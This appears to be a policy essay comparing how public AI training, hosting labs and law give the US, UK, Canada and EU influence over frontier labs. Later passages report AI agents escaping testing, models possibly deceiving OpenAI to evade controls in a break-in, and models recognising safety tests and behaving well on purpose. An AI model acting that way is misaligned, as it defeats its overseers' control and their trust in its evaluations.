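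According to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*, he went on to co-found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. He has had as good an opportunity to shape a frontier lab as almost anyone with a publicly funded doctorate. SmarterX lists him among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*.

Legg's thesis is mostly mathematics. It examines idealised agents that could learn to act well in a very wide range of environments if they had unlimited computing power, and it proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence. The last chapter ends with about four pages on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He wrote this before DeepMind existed, while Swiss taxpayers were funding his research.

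The grants may well have helped bring about DeepMind. If other agencies had turned Legg down, he might have worked on something more conventional and never become a founder. It's harder to credit Switzerland with DeepMind's work on safety. Legg doesn't mention any requirement to study risks, and his introduction to the theory draws partly on something he wrote in 1997, years before his Swiss doctorate, so the foundation was supporting an interest he already had.

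His position also doesn't show which of the lab's practices exist because of him. Finding out would require internal records, or colleagues' accounts of a test the lab ran or a release it delayed at his urging. The Swiss government had no say in whatever he changed. His career is also a poor guide to what other graduates can do, since a founder can set priorities that a new employee has to follow.

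Jan Leike's career can't serve as a second test, because the source of his funding is unclear. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) thanked the Australian National University for scholarships. The university is public, but the money could have come from a government programme, a donor or the university's own income.

His acknowledgements are better evidence of where a student's ideas on safety might come from. He thanked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, for making research workshops possible. The institute and Google DeepMind had helped pay for his travel, so a frontier lab was supporting him before he graduated. He also thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of Less Wrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's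 *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists his affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and gives a Google email address for him.

Leike and Legg had the same supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had a post at the Australian National University by the time Legg submitted his thesis in Switzerland. If Hutter gave both students a similar outlook, he carried it from one funding country to another. No single funding country controlled his influence, or that of the forum and the Californian institute.

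### Influence from inside a lab

Supporters of working inside labs argue that employees have access nobody else has. They can raise a problem while colleagues are still building a model, whereas outside testers usually see the model shortly before release or later. This advantage may be growing. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If those 17 are right, a lab's own staff may sometimes be the only people able to notice that a system is dangerous.

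Some employees say that their leaders listen. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders talked openly about the risks of self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them. A lab will also usually fill a vacancy whether or not a particular graduate applies, so if people who care about safety stay away, their places may go to people who care less.

Critics reply that employees know more but are less free to speak. Researchers publish much less after moving into industry. Geoffrey Irving also came to think that lab staff overrate the kind of research only a lab can do. Almost a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity, but staff would presumably be even more cautious about a letter their employer opposed.

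Shares give employees another reason to keep quiet. A researcher whose savings are mostly in her employer's stock loses money if a long delay lowers the company's value. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork also allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who left without promising not to criticise it, though the company said it had never done so. Staff with publicly funded doctorates would have faced the same choice as everyone else.

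Commercial pressure may matter most, because it limits what even lab leaders can do. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which makes it expensive to hold a model back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading figures in the industry were coming to agree that they might soon need to slow down, but that no lab could risk doing so alone. If the people who run the labs believe this, a new employee is unlikely to change their minds, whatever she learned as a student.

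Some researchers eventually give up and leave. Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and then joined Anthropic. Fortune reported in September 2026 on a researcher who had left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Resigning can bring public attention to a problem, but researchers who resign lose the access they joined the company to get.

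The case for working inside labs is therefore more convincing for some decisions than for others. An employee can probably get a lab to add a test or repair a weak safeguard, since this costs little and may save the company embarrassment. Publicly funded graduates may do a lot of good in this way, though no one has measured it. The case is weaker for a delay of several months that lets rivals get ahead. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* sought help with such delays from the government of the country where most of them worked, regardless of which governments had paid for their training.

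## Country comparisons: training, hosting and law as sources of influence

Appealing to the American government makes sense if a country's influence depends mainly on which labs it hosts and which laws it can enforce. Comparing the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union is a rough test of this, because all four support AI training with public money but host very different numbers of labs and have passed very different laws.

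### Four governments, four measures

Public spending on AI training is the hardest measure to compare. American federal money often reaches doctoral students through research grants, Canada's AI strategy also pays for professors and institutes, and most European doctorates depend on national budgets. No agency appears to publish comparable figures for all four, so the first column gives a relevant fact for each and can't be used to rank them.

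| | Public money for training | Labs hosted | Binding power over labs | Documented effects on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,532 full-time computing doctoral students relied mainly on federal money in 2023 | Headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; 50 notable models in 2025 | State laws in California and, from January 2027, New York; some federal power to restrict models | Labs kept new models from AISI for 17 days at the White House's request; California made published safety frameworks compulsory |
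| United Kingdom | £254 million for AI doctoral centres since 2018 | Google DeepMind's head office; offices of OpenAI and Anthropic; 1 notable model | General laws, but no statute written for frontier models | Labs try to fix weaknesses that AISI reports |
| Canada | C$125 million in 2017 for a national AI strategy, partly for training | No frontier lab's headquarters; 1 notable model | General laws; a proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025 | None clearly traceable to research funding |
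| European Union | Mostly national budgets, with no combined figure | No frontier lab's headquarters; 1 notable model | AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Most of the relevant labs signed a code of practice and discuss compliance with the Commission |

The model counts come from Stanford HAI, which uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution based there. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, and at most one of them counted as British, even though DeepMind's head office is in London. The count is therefore a better guide to where companies are headquartered than to where their researchers work.

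### Canada's support for neural networks

Canada has a better claim than almost any other country to have backed the people who made modern AI possible. Much of the support came through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity funded by governments and private donors. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, its first programme, on AI and robotics, began in 1983, and Geoffrey Hinton became a member. In an account CIFAR published, Hinton says he came to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute offered him a fellowship, which he held while teaching at the University of Toronto. He had been working in the United States, where he was reluctant to take military funding.

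Hinton studied neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Most AI researchers at the time doubted that such programs would ever work well. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on them (CIFAR, 2024). Today's frontier models are all neural networks. Hinton, Bengio and another member of the programme, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

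The federal government also funded research directly. Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* credits the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council with supporting curiosity-driven work at a time when American funding often followed fashion and served defence. Toronto Global promotes the region, and CIFAR is describing its own success, so both have reason to give Canada much of the credit. Some researchers elsewhere also kept working on neural networks, but Hinton's reasons for moving suggest that Canadian money at least affected where some of the most important work took place.

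In 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, founded the company DNNresearch. They had built a system that was far better than earlier ones at recognising objects in pictures. Google bought the company in March 2013. Both students moved to Google, while Hinton kept his professorship and divided his time between the university, Google's Toronto office and its Californian headquarters, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Google buys U of T neural networks startup*. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) presented the sale as a triumph for basic research.

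The three men later had very different kinds of influence. Krizhevsky left Google in 2017 and has had little public role since. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In November 2023 he joined the board members who removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he changed his mind within days, and Altman returned. The board said Altman hadn't been candid with it, and people still dispute how far safety was involved. Few researchers have had such a direct chance to change a frontier lab's course, and the Canadian government had no part in these events.

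Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He and Bengio, who had stayed at his university, then supported two state bills to impose binding rules on the labs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but New York's RAISE Act later passed.

Bengio has also had a more formal role as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to commission this review of the evidence at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts examine what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominated people to its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It doesn't recommend particular policies, and no lab has to act on it. Its main effect is probably to give officials in countries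 without their own testing institutes a shared account of the risks.

### Canada's influence, or theirs?

The same Canadian support went to two of the best-known people warning about AI and to one of their best-known critics, LeCun. He did a postdoc with Hinton in Toronto and joined the same CIFAR programme, but he has long dismissed the fear that AI threatens human existence, and he spent about a decade leading AI research at Meta. His case counts against the idea that the influence of the other two belongs to Canada, because we might then expect the government to be able to direct it, or at least expect other people it supported to push the same way.

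The timing also weakens the case for Canada's influence. Bengio's concern about AI risk didn't come from his doctoral training at McGill University, which ended in 1991. He made it his main concern only in 2023, after he concluded from ChatGPT that very capable systems might arrive much sooner than he had thought. Hinton's public warnings also date from 2023. He took his doctorate at Edinburgh, so Canada supported his research but didn't train him. His dislike of military funding came before his move to Canada and helped cause it.

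The International AI Safety Report is partly a British project, since the British government took the lead in commissioning it and AISI has provided its secretariat, although its chair came from Canada.

Canada can still claim some of the influence. Bengio had a secure post at a public university and no employer who would lose money if he called for stricter rules, whereas Hinton felt free to call for them only after leaving Google. A country that pays for permanent academic jobs makes it easier for experts to criticise the labs, even though it can't choose what they say. On balance, the influence belongs mostly to the individuals, and Canadian money had a much clearer effect on what AI can now do than on how carefully companies develop it.

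### DeepMind in London

Britain, unlike Canada, has a frontier lab's head office. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for around $500 million. Google had offered better terms than Facebook, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by USI, the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate. The most likely alternative owner was therefore another American company.

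The sale to Google moved final control over DeepMind's money, computing power and products to California. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis runs the combined lab from London but reports to Alphabet.

British ministers had only narrow powers to intervene in takeovers when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Under the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, they can review the sale of an AI company and block it on security grounds. They could use the Act if a foreign company tried to buy a similar company now, but they can't use it to reverse the DeepMind sale.

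Britain might not have more influence today if DeepMind had stayed independent. The company lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Alphabet wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. Without an owner that rich, DeepMind might never have become a frontier lab. The founders secured one safety condition in the sale to Google, which reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board but never published the members' names. They won it as private individuals selling a company. One of them had a Swiss-funded doctorate, but neither the Swiss nor the British government was a party to the deal.

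The UK still benefits considerably from DeepMind's presence in London. The lab's staff pay British taxes, are protected by British employment and whistleblowing law, and live close enough for AISI to recruit them, as it did Geoffrey Irving. Ministers can easily meet the lab's leaders, and British courts can enforce general laws, such as data protection law, against its London offices.

The British government has very little control over when a lab releases a model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the voluntary Seoul Commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only later. The company said it was keeping its promises. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google, but no British law required it to publish the information on time.

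Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments no later than the day they release a new frontier model.

### The European Union's powers

The EU hosts few of the labs' senior decision-makers, but its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

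*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the EU AI Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents about a model's training and testing. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, limit the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. During talks with the office, a company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

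The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

There is little evidence so far of what this has changed. The European Commission reports that it has held technical discussions with developers since August 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks, and that most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed before the Commission could fine anyone, perhaps because enforcement was coming, or because they already did most of what the code required. Meta refused to sign, which suggests that the code imposed some burden. The Commission has an interest in describing its discussions as useful, and without published details, outsiders can't tell which tests a lab added because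 of them.

### California and New York

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) announced the first of the two state laws. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set the level of danger at which a company has to stop, so each company largely writes its own rules. But if a lab's framework promises outside testing before every major release, and a manager skips the test because a rival is about to launch, the lab can now be fined up to $1 million for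 what would have been only a broken promise before 2026.

The legislature noted that the main developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 therefore made compulsory a norm that began in the industry. This matters for the argument about training because the researchers who helped write those early frameworks may have influenced the law more than anyone intended when they were students.

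SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees who report a danger, if their job is to manage the most serious risks. *A Right to Warn* called for similar protection in 2024. Safety researchers at Californian labs are now in a stronger position to act on their concerns, regardless of who funded their doctorates.

New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and thresholds. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it applies to labs based in California. The table compares the three laws.

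| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026, for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Specific power to evaluate models | Yes, including source code | No | No |
| Largest fine | For general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

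The American fines are small for a frontier lab. Even for a developer that only just reaches the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably matter more.

The state laws are also vulnerable to federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), a White House official says that a patchwork of such laws would undermine American innovation. If the courts or Congress side with the White House, the United States could lose most of the binding power listed in its row of the first table.

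### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Even a law written for AI, such as SB 53, may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or damage on a huge scale, and the break-in caused no known injuries. The break-in might still count if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute that for a long time.

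California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under much older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped from testing, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

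California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If that is accurate, an official with subpoena power learned of more than 53 incidents that the public, and presumably most foreign governments, had not heard about. No country could have obtained that information on the grounds that it had trained some of OpenAI's staff.

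Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations. The civil penalties are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so an order to change how the company tests its models would matter much more. The court hasn't ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI had already promised stronger isolation and monitoring before Bonta sued. The lawsuit is therefore good evidence that California can investigate OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that the state has changed how the company behaves.

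### Which measure fits best

Of the three sources, training is the least closely linked to documented effects. Canada supported some of the most influential people in the field for decades, but there is no clear case of this helping its government bring about a change at a frontier lab. Britain has put £254 million into AI doctoral centres since 2018, but the changes labs have made for Britain came through AISI's testing, and some of AISI's leading staff trained elsewhere.

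Hosting gives a country more influence than training does, at least when it hosts a headquarters. The White House's hold on AISI's access was a request, but the labs complied, presumably to avoid a dispute with a government that could restrict their business. DeepMind's head office in London didn't give Britain a way to prevent the hold. An office brings jobs and contacts, but the people who can block a release may be in another country.

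The EU is the best evidence that law can be a source of influence. Like Canada, it hosts no frontier lab's headquarters and produced only one notable model in 2025, but its law now requires the labs to answer its questions. New York is a similar case on a smaller scale, although its law has not had time to produce effects.

However, Canada couldn't get the same result just by copying the AI Act. The EU has about 450 million people and Canada about 41 million, so a lab that disliked Canada's rules could leave its market more easily than the EU's. Law seems to give a government influence when the government also has a large market or the company's headquarters. With that qualification, law matches the effects better than hosting alone, and much better than training.

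Britain fits this pattern least well, because labs respond to AISI without any legal duty. They presumably cooperate because its testers find weaknesses that the companies want to know about, but AISI would lose that influence if the labs withdrew its access.

### The experts behind the rules

Supporters of public training reasonably reply that somebody has to write the rules and check whether companies follow them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. The group's leaders included academics from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, and the California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

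Enforcement also needs technical experts. A lawyer can check whether a lab has filed its quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally, but it takes someone who has trained and tested such models to notice that the lab's test for deception was too easy, or that the model may have recognised the test and behaved well on purpose. Without that expertise, a company could comply with the law just by filing the summary, even if its tests were poor.

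Regulators are short of such people. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models at the European AI Office is small, and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. New York's oversight office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, and Spangler reports that he is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company.

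New York is trying to get more technical help. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight office (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In November the state announced a research centre to study whether AI systems are safe and secure (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). The attorney general also created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

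Training therefore matters indirectly, but a regulator can hire experts whose training it did not pay for. The European AI Office, for example, hired Jan Brauner after Britain had helped to train him. Even a staff of 160 is smaller than one year's intake at Britain's newest AI training centres, so a shortage of suitable public jobs, pay and experience is a more likely difficulty than a shortage of graduates.

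### Limits of the comparison

Four cases are too few to separate three possible causes, especially when the cases also differ in wealth, population, investment and military alliances. Someone who thinks the EU's discussions with labs achieved nothing could conclude from the same table that hosting matters most. The causes also affect each other. Good universities attract labs, and a state with many labs has more reason to regulate them and more experts to consult when it does.

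The periods being compared also differ. Canada's support for Hinton began in the 1980s, while the EU's enforcement powers are four months old. If today's doctoral students shape the labs in the 2040s, a comparison made in 2026 will not include that influence. The laws may also look stronger now than they will after companies have found ways around them.

The most serious problem may be that personal influence, unlike law, usually leaves no record. When California requires a framework, anyone can read the statute and the resulting document. When a researcher with a Canadian or British doctorate persuades her manager to run one more test, there may be no record outside the company, and she may not connect it to who funded her. A comparison of documented effects will therefore make law look more influential, and training less influential, than they are. But the bias would have to be very large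 for Canada's influence to equal the EU's, because private persuasion by former students wouldn't let the Canadian government demand a document or keep a model off the market.
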